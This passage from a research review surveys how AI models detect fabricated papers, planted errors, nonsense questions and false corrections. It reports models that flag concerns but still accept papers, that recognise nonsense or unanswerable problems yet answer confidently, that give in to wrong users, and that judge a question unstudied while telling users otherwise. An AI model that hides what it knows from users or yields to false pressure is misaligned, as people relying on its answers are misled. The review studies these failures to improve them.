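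4. Another copy searches the altered paper, knowing that it contains a broken claim. If it finds the error, the researchers discard that error.
5. The researchers keep one altered version of each remaining paper.

GPT 5 wrote 9,154 errors, of which 265 ended up in the benchmark. Gemini contributed another 448, so the benchmark contains 713 papers with one error each.

Five models then read the papers as PDFs and returned up to ten suspicious excerpts from each, most serious first. The researchers compared each excerpt with the passages the error affected. They used the formula that Sakai and colleagues had used for titles, but counted words instead of characters. An excerpt counted as correct if fewer than half the words differed or if a judging model identified it as the error. This automatic scoring matched human judgement in 246 of the 253 cases on which two annotators agreed.

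| Model | Error in its first excerpt | In its first three | In its first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT 5 did best partly because it flagged more passages, typically nine per paper compared with four for Gemini. At that rate, a reader would have to check about 22 passages for each planted error it found. Some of the other passages may contain real flaws from the original papers, which the scoring doesn't count.

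The scores understate how many errors models notice in general, because step 4 removed errors that the model inserting them could find. Each model had found about half of the errors that reached that step. The benchmark contains no unaltered papers, so it can't measure how often models raise false alarms. Newer versions have since replaced the models tested.

A test from November 2026 used more recent models and included clean papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 new papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as a mismatch between methods and results, and ranged from subtle to blatant. One of the reviewers was the researchers' own system, Skepthical, which opens the cited papers and checks numbers and mathematics with code.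 The table shows the share of errors that some of the reviewers found, by type for astrophysics and overall for both fields:

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All, astrophysics | All, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, short request | 9% | 56% | 33% | 49% | 37% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% | 72% |
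| Claude Code, long instructions | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% | 81% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% | 77% |

Instructions made a large difference to how many errors Claude Code found in astrophysics papers. In this test, the agent ran Opus 4.7 and could execute programs. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, it read each paper, wrote no scripts, and found 29% of the errors. Given 978 lines of instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts and found 61%. Xi and colleagues cite a similar result for the older GPT-4, which found more flaws when researchers asked it to look for errors than when they asked for a review.

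Even with the long instructions, Claude Code never opened a cited paper, although it had access to arXiv. Skepthical always opens the cited papers, and it found far more of the citation errors in astrophysics. In machine learning, opening the sources made no clear difference, probably because the models had already learned that literature. GPT-5.5 found 58% of the citation errors in machine learning and 18% in astrophysics. A model working in an unfamiliar field therefore needs a procedure that forces it to open the sources.

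Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, and checks by Zubeldia and colleagues rejected only three as clearly wrong. Their "false-positive rate" of 2.8% is the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of genuine papers flagged. Clean papers averaged about seven flags each, so anyone who treated each flag as a sign of fabrication would suspect nearly every honest author. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

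A model that can find planted mistakes may still miss invented data. In one task from *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), AI agents review a manuscript and its dataset, in which every result ends in the same digit. If last digits were random, the chance of even ten values all matching would be one in a billion. A simple count of last digits would have exposed these data in any field, but only Claude Code with Opus 4.7 noticed the pattern. The other agents criticised smaller flaws instead. A single task isn't enough to rank the agents.

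### Papers with invented results

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested AI reviewers on fabricated papers. GPT-5 wrote the papers on topics in AI research, made up all the results and presented them in six ways. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, scored each paper, and the researchers averaged the scores.

They set two thresholds for acceptance, using 200 real submissions to ICLR, another machine learning conference. The higher threshold was an average score of 7, which they chose to match the conference's own acceptance rate of about 32% as closely as possible. The lower was 6.67, which a paper with scores of 7, 7 and 6 would pass. The conference had accepted an estimated half or more of the real submissions that scored at least 6.67.

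Depending on how they were presented, 49% to 82% of the invented papers passed the lower threshold and 32% to 67% passed the higher one. They therefore did at least as well as real submissions. The papers that claimed the largest improvements did best, although implausibly large effects should make a reviewer suspicious.

As a reviewer, o3 raised integrity concerns about 26% to 51% of papers, depending on the group. It still gave accepting scores to 26% to 52% of the papers it had concerns about. The other two models raised far fewer concerns, so their rates of accepting papers they had flagged are based on only a few papers.

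Jiang and colleagues then asked the models to check for fabrication as part of the review. On a mixed set of 50 real and 50 invented papers, at least one reviewer raised a concern about 86% of the papers, up from 57%. But the share that passed the higher threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. Raising a concern evidently did not affect the models' scores. The researchers recommend that no paper with an integrity flag receive an accepting score unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag.

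They also measured how well the flags separated the real papers from the invented ones. The last column below applies their results to a base rate of 5%:

| Model and task | Invented papers flagged | Real papers flagged | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, review and check | 81.6% | 44.9% | 9% |
| o3, check only | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| o4-mini, check only | 64% | 74% | 4% |
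| GPT-4.1, check only | 24% | 12% | 10% |

The o3 model was the most accurate detector when it reviewed and checked a paper at the same time. If it read 1,000 papers, 50 of them fabricated, it would flag 41 of the fabricated papers and 427 of the 950 genuine ones. A flag would therefore raise the probability that a paper is fabricated from 5% to only about 9%. Its likelihood ratio, the share of fabricated papers it flags divided by the share of genuine ones, is 1.8. GPT-4.1 had a slightly higher ratio but missed three-quarters of the fabricated papers. The test had only 50 papers in each group, so the difference between the two ratios could easily be due to chance.

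These results are poor even though the models could have used writing style as a clue, since GPT-5 wrote all the invented papers and people presumably wrote most of the real ones. However, newer models have superseded all three reviewers, which also read the papers without any tools. The models that Zubeldia and colleagues tested are probably better at spotting invented papers, but their test contained no wholly invented ones.

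### Detecting invention or AI authorship

In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) looked for invented results in a paper's tables. They built a dataset called FabTab from 1,012 recent human-written papers on language technology and 976 that GPT-4o generated on similar topics, with made-up results. They reasoned that a language model can easily imitate a table's labels, such as the names of methods and tests, but has more trouble with the numbers that real experiments produce.

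To measure this, they had a separate language model read the labels and the digits separately and recorded how predictable each was. The usual measure is perplexity. If the model gives each successive piece of text a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. In general:

PPL = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text before seeing it. The detector subtracts the perplexity of the labels from that of the digits, then takes a logarithm to shrink extreme values while keeping the sign:

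d = PPL(digits) − PPL(labels)

mismatch = sign(d) × ln(1 + |d|)

For example, if the labels have a perplexity of 20 and the digits have a perplexity of 60, then d is 40 and the mismatch is ln 41, or 3.7. If the digits have a perplexity of only 30, the mismatch is 2.4. A high value means the numbers are unusual for a table with such ordinary labels.

The full detector combines this mismatch with simpler features. The invented tables had more repeated values and more neatly sorted columns, while the real ones had more decimal places and more numbers that were differences or percentage changes between other numbers. The detector takes the median of each feature across a paper's tables. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, then scores the paper.

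Huang and colleagues trained the detector on papers by GPT-4o and also tested it on 197 papers by a newer model, GPT-5.2, alongside 203 human-written ones. They set the threshold to flag about 5% of human-written papers. The last row again assumes a base rate of 5%:

| | GPT-4o, used in training | GPT-5.2, new to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.987 | 0.883 |
| Invented papers caught | 93.3% | 21.8% |
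| Human-written papers flagged | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Share of flags that would be right | 48% | 18% |

An AUROC of 0.883 sounds good, but at this threshold the detector misses nearly four in five of the GPT-5.2 papers.

People also struggled to tell the tables apart. Three doctoral students in computer science looked at 25 invented and 25 real tables without the surrounding papers, and their AUROC was 0.66. That is better than guessing, but three people are too few to show how well experts can do, and a reviewer would normally have the paper's text too.

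More seriously, the detector may recognise AI authorship rather than invention. In the dataset, language models wrote every paper with invented results, and people wrote every paper with real ones. Sorted columns or few decimal places might come from how the model lays out tables, whether or not the results are real. In that case, the detector could flag an honest author who let a model format the tables, and miss a fabricator who typed in made-up numbers by hand. The drop on GPT-5.2 papers fits this explanation, although a newer model may also invent more realistic numbers.

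AI-written papers show signs of their origin even when the experiments are real. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired 390 AI-written papers with human-written papers on the same problems. Of the AI papers, 143 came from FARS, a system that runs its own experiments before writing them up. The researchers define scientific slop as a failure to connect the parts of a paper's reasoning and measure it in six ways. One measure is the share of sections, figures and tables that no other section mentions. If a paper has ten sections, figures and tables in total and other sections mention only three of them, it scores 0.7. Another measure is the share of citations that the paper doesn't relate to any other work.

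A score combining the six measures identified the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs, compared with 68.7% for Binoculars, a general detector of AI text. The cross-reference measure alone reached 90.5%. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the combined score detected 27% of the AI papers and the cross-reference measure detected 65%.

These measures partly reflect the quality of the writing, since they also distinguished rejected from accepted ICLR papers in every year from 2017 to 2025, including years before chatbots were available. All the human-written papers in the pairs had been good enough for leading venues, which probably made them easier to tell apart from the AI papers. The score is also easy to manipulate. When Oh and colleagues told a model which problems to fix, it added needless cross-references throughout the conclusion of one paper. The pharmacist could not use these measures to tell whether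 a trial's results are real.

### Models that run code and reanalyse data

A model that can run a paper's code has better evidence of whether the experiments took place. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, gave a coding agent 144 AI-written papers and their code. The agent works in four steps:

1. List every numerical result in the paper, along with the figures.
2. Search the code and saved results for anything that supports or contradicts each one.
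3. Run the code if the answer is still unclear.
4. Classify the result as verified, fabricated or impossible to verify.

Of the 6,978 results and figures, the agent verified 50.0%, could not settle 28.8% and classified 21.2% as fabricated. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, supposedly from repeated trials of a system, but the code had set the rate to 0.85 and added random noise.

Human experts examined the agent's accusations in 30 of the papers. They confirmed 142 of 144 (98.6%) when the agent was Claude Code and 270 of 337 (80.1%) when it was OpenAI's Codex. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code because it made fewer false accusations, but did not measure how many fabrications it missed. The Codex results suggest that Claude Code missed many. If both agents counted results in the same way, these papers contained at least 270 fabrications, and Claude Code found at most 53% of them.

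Chen and colleagues use "fabrication" for any conflict between a paper and its code or data, including wrong formulas and programming bugs. In their breakdown of causes, about 40% of the cases used simulated data or preset values instead of real data or measurements. These are clearly invented results, but many of the other cases could be honest errors.

The rate also varied widely between sources. The agent classified only 0.4% of the results in FARS papers as fabricated, but more than half of those from another automated system. A detector of AI writing would treat both groups as suspicious.

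Some of the papers came from Agents4Science, a conference for research written mainly by AI, where AI reviewers had already assessed them. Those reviewers raised concerns about only 142 (13.8%) of the 1,027 fabrications that the coding agent found in these papers. Of the reviews that noticed a problem, 63% relied on contradictions within the paper and only 4% on a mismatch with the code.

Most clinical and social research has no such record of every step, but researchers may share their data. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 to test the main claims of 180 published studies by writing and running its own analysis code. It produced a usable effect size for 169 studies. It reached the original conclusion in 80% of those, but came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect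 in only 24%. For some studies, the team had only data from a later replication, which made a match less likely.

Human analysts had also reanalysed 82 of the studies. For these studies, the model matched the original effect size 40% of the time, compared with 28% for the analysts. The analysts could choose their own methods instead of following the paper, so this doesn't show that the model was more accurate.

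A mismatch in such a reanalysis is weak evidence of fabrication. Across the 169 studies, 76% failed to match the original effect size closely, and presumably most of them were genuine. Even if every fabricated study failed to match, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.3. A match isn't very reassuring either, since an author who invents a dataset can calculate the published results from it.

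Invented data can fit a known law too closely to be real. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) describes electrical circuit measurements that a language model made up. The noise was close to a normal distribution, and the voltage rose with the current, as it should. But the data fitted Ohm's law, which relates the two, to within about 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, while real measurements were off by about 10⁻³. No ordinary instrument is that precise, so the model had presumably calculated one column from the other. This check requires only school physics, but few fields have such an exact law to test against.

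### AI tools for investigators

Investigators already use AI to screen published papers, usually for one sign of fabrication at a time. Adrian Barnett of Queensland University of Technology led a study in *The BMJ* that screened 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. According to SciTechDaily, the system flagged more than 250,000 whose wording resembled that of papers retracted for suspected fabrication. That is about one paper in ten, but how many of them came from paper mills depends on the false alarm rate. If the system flagged 5% of genuine papers, about 120,000 flags would be false. The flags could still help investigators choose which papers to examine first.

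Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026) reports that investigators are also using detectors to locate manipulated areas in images. Experts in the article warn against treating the detectors as a "universal truth machine" and say that they are struggling to keep up with the scale and complexity of the problem.

The same technology helps fabricators. In *How AI will end science fraud*, Schneider (2026) writes that chemists who once faked spectra by stitching pieces together can now generate them with AI, along with the raw data. AI can also find tiny duplications in spectra that look harmless, but a search for copied pieces won't expose a spectrum that a model generated from scratch. A journal would need evidence from outside the file, such as the instrument's records or a repeat measurement of the same sample.

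*Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automatically compares references with real papers. It flagged most of a set of confirmed fake references from a 2025 machine learning conference. The test set contained only fakes, so the result doesn't show how often the tool would flag a real reference with a careless mistake.

Researchers could also test models on papers retracted for fraud, such as those collected for *Retractions Revisited*, instead of on planted errors and AI-written papers. For that collection, two language models sorted 16,663 retraction notices by cause, and a third settled the 297 cases on which they disagreed. The models identified 1,540 papers retracted for fraud, and *Retractions Revisited* paired 800 of them with genuine papers from the same journals and years.

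A model with web access could pass such a test by looking up the retraction notices. Models without it would probably have to judge most papers by their content. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) found that three models running offline rarely identified retracted articles as retracted, even in well-known cases. They also rarely mislabeled sound articles as retracted.

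## How models treat fabricated claims in a prompt

A reviewer expects to find faults in a paper, but most people who put a claim into a prompt only want an answer that uses it. The pharmacist asked for a new dosing note and did not ask the model to check the kidney trial. The model has to notice the problem without being asked and tell the user about it.

### Bixonimania

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye disease called bixonimania, in which blue light from screens supposedly caused sore eyes and pink eyelids. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she wanted to show her students how a claim gets from the web into a chatbot's answers. The team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review), according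 to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

The team planted obvious clues in the preprints. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser", and his university does not exist. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a randomised trial of "made-up individuals" and thanks the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". Other clues take a little general knowledge to spot. The trial's "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which run from green to red. The trial also reports skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which only has types I to VI.

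The numbers also fail several ordinary checks, whether or not the team intended this:

- The abstract divides 50 participants between two groups, but the baseline table has 50 in each group.
- Two baseline measurements differ with p < 0.001, including the eyelid score that the light was supposed to change. Random assignment would rarely produce even one such difference.
- The exposed group started with a mean eyelid score of 7 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the mean then rose by 3. Unless rounding hides a lower figure, every participant ended on the highest possible score.
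- The mean ages are 32.5 and 31.8, with standard deviations of 7.2 and 6.8. These give a p-value of about 0.62, but the table has 0.52, and rounding can't explain the difference.

A model could have found all four problems without knowing any dermatology or recognising a single joke.

Smithsonian magazine reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted the disease. Some questions named bixonimania, while others only described discoloured eyelids. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the chatbots first went through conjunctivitis and allergies, then asked about screen time, and suggested bixonimania only after ruling out the alternatives. These examples show that chatbots could repeat the claim, but not how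 often they did.

The journal *Cureus* also published a paper that treated bixonimania as real. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes. One sentence of their discussion presents bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition and cites one of the preprints. *Cureus* retracted the paper in March 2026.

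Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, although she doesn't describe comparing their answers from before and after the citation appeared. The citation should have carried almost no weight, because it only repeated the preprint's claim.

### Learning a claim in training or reading it in a search result

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to see whether the invented disease would enter language models through Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that many models are trained on. She expected some filter to keep the preprints out and was surprised to find none. But the first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024, and chatbots were repeating the claim by April. Developers usually need months to collect data, train a model and release it, so these early answers probably came from live search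 results. Later answers could have come from either training or search. Asking the same question with the search tool switched off would help to tell which.

If a model finds the preprint in a search, it can check the wavelengths, the group sizes and the funder. If it learned the claim in training, it may retain only the association between "bixonimania", blue light and pink eyelids. It then needs to look for a document to check.

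Even a search may return only part of a document. The abstract of the second preprint contains the wrong wavelengths and the impossible skin types but doesn't mention the made-up participants or the Sideshow Bob Foundation, so a model that reads only the abstract would miss the most obvious clues.

The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* in April 2026 because of its "fabricated and non-authentic content". A model that searches for the paper can now find the withdrawal notice, but a model that learned the claim from the original page may keep repeating it until its developers retrain it.

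### BullshitBench

The claim about bixonimania is false but makes sense, since blue light could in principle affect eyelids. Nonsense claims need a different test, so Peter Gostev created BullshitBench. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, described the results in early 2026. The second version has 100 questions across software, finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions use real technical terms in sentences that sound normal, and 13 techniques to make them meaningless.

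Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade every answer, and the benchmark averages their points. Suppose a user asks how far to lower "the osmotic entropy of the dose gradient" in patients over 70. These invented replies illustrate the grades:

| Grade | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Green: clear pushback | 2 | "This isn't a quantity anyone can measure, so I can't suggest a target. What are you trying to adjust?" |
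| Amber: partial recognition | 1 | "I'm not sure this term has an agreed meaning, so be careful with any figure. You could try lowering it by 20%." |
| Red: accepted nonsense | 0 | "Lower it by 20% and check kidney function after a week." |

Arena tested 88 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. The share of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%:

| Model | Clear pushback |
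|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent version | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

Developers have since released newer models, so the ranking is out of date. Larger models tended to score higher, but DeepSeek V3.2 did much worse than Qwen 3.5 despite having many more parameters. Arena concludes that developers can probably train models to push back.

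Having models write out their reasoning before answering often didn't help, and in several model families it lowered the score. Arena suggests that developers train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive, so the models use the extra reasoning mostly to build an answer rather than to question the premise.

The benchmark contains only nonsense questions, so a model that rejected every question as meaningless would score 100%. The scores therefore don't measure how a model treats a sensible question that uses unfamiliar words.

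### Does noticing count if the user isn't told?

*BullshitBench v2*, a critique by the independent analyst Ashita Orbis, re-examined 8,000 of the graded answers. Its main objection is that the grades mix two abilities, noticing the nonsense and refusing to go along with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, pointed out that "fiduciary intensity" was not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system on it. All three judges gave it zero, the same score as a model that noticed nothing.

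A text search for phrases such as "not a real concept" found explicit recognition of the fabrication in 194 of 3,242 red answers, or 6%. A broader search that included words like "metaphor" raised the share to about 25%, but the added words were more common in red answers than in green ones. They are therefore poor evidence of recognition, and Ashita Orbis treats 6% as the defensible figure.

Counting those 194 answers as amber would barely change the ranking. The DeepSeek models' average score would rise from 0.43 to 0.48 out of 2, and the Anthropic models' from 1.35 to 1.36. This suggests that few low scores come from models that openly recognised the nonsense and then answered anyway, although a text search can't detect models that recognised it but didn't mention it.

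The second objection concerns length. The judges are told to consider whether the answer dominates the pushback, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Ashita Orbis compared 25 pairs of results, each from one model at two reasoning levels. More reasoning lowered the score in 11 pairs, raised it in 8 and made no clear difference in 6. Scores fell by an average of 0.11 points where more reasoning made the answers longer and rose by an average of 0.04 where it made them shorter.

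A length penalty could explain this pattern, but so could models writing more whenever they accept the premise. In one of the critique's own examples, Gemini 3 Pro rejected a question when answering without reasoning. With reasoning, it called the same question "magnificent" and answered at length. Ashita Orbis sees deeper understanding in the second answer, but the judges seem right to have given it zero, since the user would be left believing that the question made sense.

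All three judges gave the same grade to only about 70% of the answers, and the Gemini judge hardly ever used amber. The GPT judge graded OpenAI's models more favourably than the other two judges did. The Claude judge did not do the same for Anthropic's models, so a biased judge is unlikely to explain their lead.

The critique also presents the best defence of the benchmark, which is that only what the model tells users can protect them. If a model detects that a medical term is invented but still gives instructions based on it, the pharmacist may follow them. This defence is convincing for judging safety, but a developer who wants to improve the model also needs to know which step failed. The developer needs to improve the model's checks if it missed the invented term, or its reporting if it detected the term but didn't tell the user.

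### Questions that have no answer

A prompt can also lack the information needed for an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram. The owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The model should ask for the weight or give the dose as a formula.

The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They include questions with false premises, missing details or outdated information, and questions whose answer nobody knows. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the mathematics and science questions by taking ordinary problems and deleting everything before the final question. They also kept answerable questions so that a model could not do well by refusing everything.

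A model passes if it doesn't give a definite answer, for instance by expressing uncertainty or adding a caveat. This is more lenient than BullshitBench, where a caveat followed by an answer would usually get amber at best. A small language model graded the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested how well 20 models from 2024 and 2025 abstain from answering. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Making a model larger had almost no effect. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and did worse even in mathematics and science. When one of them had more room to reason, it solved more of the answerable problems but did not abstain more often, and on one dataset it abstained less.

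An instruction describing when not to answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without making them refuse many more answerable questions. The models in this test are now old, but in BullshitBench, too, extra reasoning often made models more likely to answer a bad question.

### When the user cites a source

A user can also insist that the model is wrong and cite a book as evidence. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could tell a valid correction from a false one. Each model first answered questions in law, health, science and other subjects several times, and the researchers kept those it answered consistently. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right, and for the right answer if it had been wrong.

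The user disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the demand or cited a textbook. The user cited real textbooks when right and invented ones when wrong. The models could not look the books up, and the user never said what they contained.

Counting only how often a model gives in would reward stubbornness, so Basta and colleagues separated two quantities. Let H be the share of cases in which the model gives in when the user is right, and F the share when the user is wrong. The function z converts each share to a position on the normal curve:

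d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model is better at telling right users from wrong ones. A negative c means that it gives in easily to both. Two invented models show the difference:

| | Gives in when the user is right | Gives in when the user is wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Model B | 90% | 70% | 0.76 | −0.90 |

Model B accepts more valid corrections, but mainly because it accepts nearly everything.

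Across the kinds of pressure in the experiment, two versions of GPT-6 Luna gave in to a wrong user at most 25% of the time and had a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. Three small Ministral models gave in 53% to 81% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 55% to 97%, and all four had a d′ below 0.9. Llama 3.3 gave in at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong. When the user only asked the models to double-check, they changed a correct answer in 0% to 21% of conversations, so the pressure caused most of the reversals.

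Compared with plain disagreement, a cited textbook made five of the seven models more likely to give in and four of them worse at telling whether the user was right. This is surprising because a model that recognised the real textbooks could have used them as a clue. Stronger wording had little effect, and it made the GPT-6 models give in less often. An invented reference in a prompt may therefore be more persuasive than strongly worded disagreement.

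Basta and colleagues then told three of the models to change an answer only if an argument or fact survived a second look. When the user claimed expertise, Llama gave in to wrong users 11% of the time, down from 97%, but it also accepted only 38% of valid corrections, down from 99%. GPT-6 Luna resisted both kinds of user more often and was no better at telling them apart. Only Llama got better at telling them apart, and part of its gain may reflect how rarely it had resisted before. The models had no way to check the claims, so the instruction could change how cautious they were but gave them no new evidence.

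In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-service agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five of the seven never made an unauthorised change, including Llama, which had abandoned nearly every correct answer in the first experiment. Ministral 3B made one in 58 of 672 conversations, usually after the user claimed authority. A clear rule and a reliable verification message seem to protect a model better than its own judgement of who is right. A similar rule for the pharmacist might be never to change a dosing note before someone has checked the trial's registration, though Basta and colleagues did not test such rules.

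### Noticing a problem without saying so

Some models identify a problem but still give an answer that doesn't reflect it, like the AI reviewers that raised concerns about invented papers and then accepted them. In AbstentionBench, reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the same gap in five open reasoning models. They gave the models mathematics problems with missing or impossible conditions and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem had no solution. The models did so for only 17% to 54% of the problems. In one wrong answer, a model assumed a shipping charge that was not in the problem.

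The researchers then interrupted the reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had reasoned in circles until it ran out of space, it now correctly replied that it didn't know. They also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to separate answerable from unanswerable problems. By the end of the reasoning, its accuracy was usually above 80%. The classifier may have picked up on odd wording in the altered problems, but together the two results suggest that the models often had the information they needed.

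Monitoring this internal signal and steering the model towards "I don't know" raised correct abstention from 54% to 78% in the best of the five models. That model's accuracy on answerable problems fell by less than two percentage points.

The gap can be much larger in recent models. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 research questions from papers that a conference had accepted as new and that appeared after the models' training. Each model searched the earlier literature and answered a researcher who wanted to know whether anyone had studied the question. In a fresh session, the same model received the papers it had found and had to reply yes or no. The right answer was always no:

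| Model | Judged the question unstudied | Said so plainly in an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |

GPT-6 Astra judged 39 of the 40 questions correctly but gave a plain answer to only 3. The six models were also 89% to 99% accurate on a mixture of studied and unstudied questions, so the judgements did not just reflect a tendency to reply no.

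The ordinary answers rarely stated that someone had already done the research. Usually, they stated that the question was open but described earlier papers as having answered most of it. Of 43 claims that a paper came very close to answering the question, 34 were wrong, and the models rejected 31 of those when checking the papers separately. When someone had already studied a question and the model had the relevant paper, its answer stated this plainly at least 88% of the time.

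A closely related paper seems to cause much of the vagueness. When Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that shared only the general topic, the share of vague answers fell from 61% to 33%. Among 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but also had larger gaps between their judgements and their answers.

Telling the models to begin with their judgement helped only a little. When all six had the same papers, the share of plain answers rose from 52% to 63%. The opening sentence was usually right, but the text that followed still made the question sound partly answered. Building the answer from separate steps worked much better:

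1. In a fresh session, the model judges whether anyone has studied the question.
2. It checks how much of the question each cited paper covers, using the full text if possible.
3. A fixed template puts the judgement first, then what the closest paper leaves unanswered, then the other papers as related work.

This raised the share of plain answers to 92% across the six models. For GPT-6 Astra with its own search results, the share rose from 8% to 95%. The wording of the request also affected the share. On a separate set of 30 open questions, asking Astra which studies had addressed the question and what they found raised its plain answers from 3% to 80%.

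Other AI models graded how plain the answers were, and a template that opens with the judgement is bound to score well on that. Its effect on readers is less certain. When AI models played researchers deciding whether to pursue a project, one pair gave about the same advice overall after reading the rebuilt answers, while another pair became noticeably more positive.

Zyskind studied novelty, but a model could handle the kidney trial in the same way. It could check the totals, references and registration separately, then report the results in a fixed template that puts any failed check first. The template would be only as reliable as those checks. It would suit a sum that is plainly wrong, but it would be risky for an overall verdict on fabrication, because a model like o3, which flagged 45% of genuine papers, would state its false accusations more clearly.

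## Training a model to apply the checks

A fixed template works only when someone has already chosen the checks, and the pharmacist didn't ask for any. To train a model to start the checks on its own, a developer has to choose what the model should produce, which examples it should learn from and how to score its answers. The developer also has to test whether the skill carries over to fields that were absent from training.

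### A verdict or a procedure

A developer can train a model to read a paper and output one number, the probability that the paper is fabricated. Alternatively, the developer can train it to work through a procedure:

1. Copy each figure together with the sentence it came from.
2. Choose the checks whose conditions the paper meets, and run them in code.
3. Open the cited papers and the registry entry.
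4. Look for an innocent explanation of each failed check.
5. Estimate a probability and write to the user.

Training a model to give only a verdict takes little preparation, because each example needs just a paper and a label. The model may also pick up faint combinations of features that nobody has named. It answers in seconds, which would suit a journal that screens thousands of submissions. But a verdict of 0.7 on the kidney trial gives the pharmacist nothing to check or ask the authors about. The developer can't easily tell whether the model based the number on the patient counts or on the authors' English.

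A procedure produces findings that anyone can verify, such as that groups of 104 and 98 don't add up to a trial's 212 patients. It should also carry over better to unfamiliar fields, because arithmetic is the same in every field while normal wording varies. However, it costs more to train and run, and it covers only the checks that someone thought to include.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar comparison on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained some models to write criticisms of programs and others only to predict whether someone had inserted a bug. In the tenth of cases where the largest verdict-only model was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. This comparison favours the critics because a criticism can name several possible problems. It also doesn't show how often the verdict-only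 model was right when the critics failed. Still, a model trained only on verdicts evidently overlooks many faults that a similar model can point out.

The model must look things up as well as write criticism. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes two earlier AI reviewers, DeepReviewer and ReviewRL, that were trained without tools. This limited their ability to compare a paper with existing research. InternReviewer learns to search the literature as part of writing a review. Such training may be necessary, since Claude Code never opened a cited paper in the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, even when given long instructions.

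The procedure is the better choice for the pharmacist, with the probability as its last step. A quick verdict could still help a journal decide which papers to put through the full procedure first.

### Examples and their genuine twins

Training examples can come from four sources:

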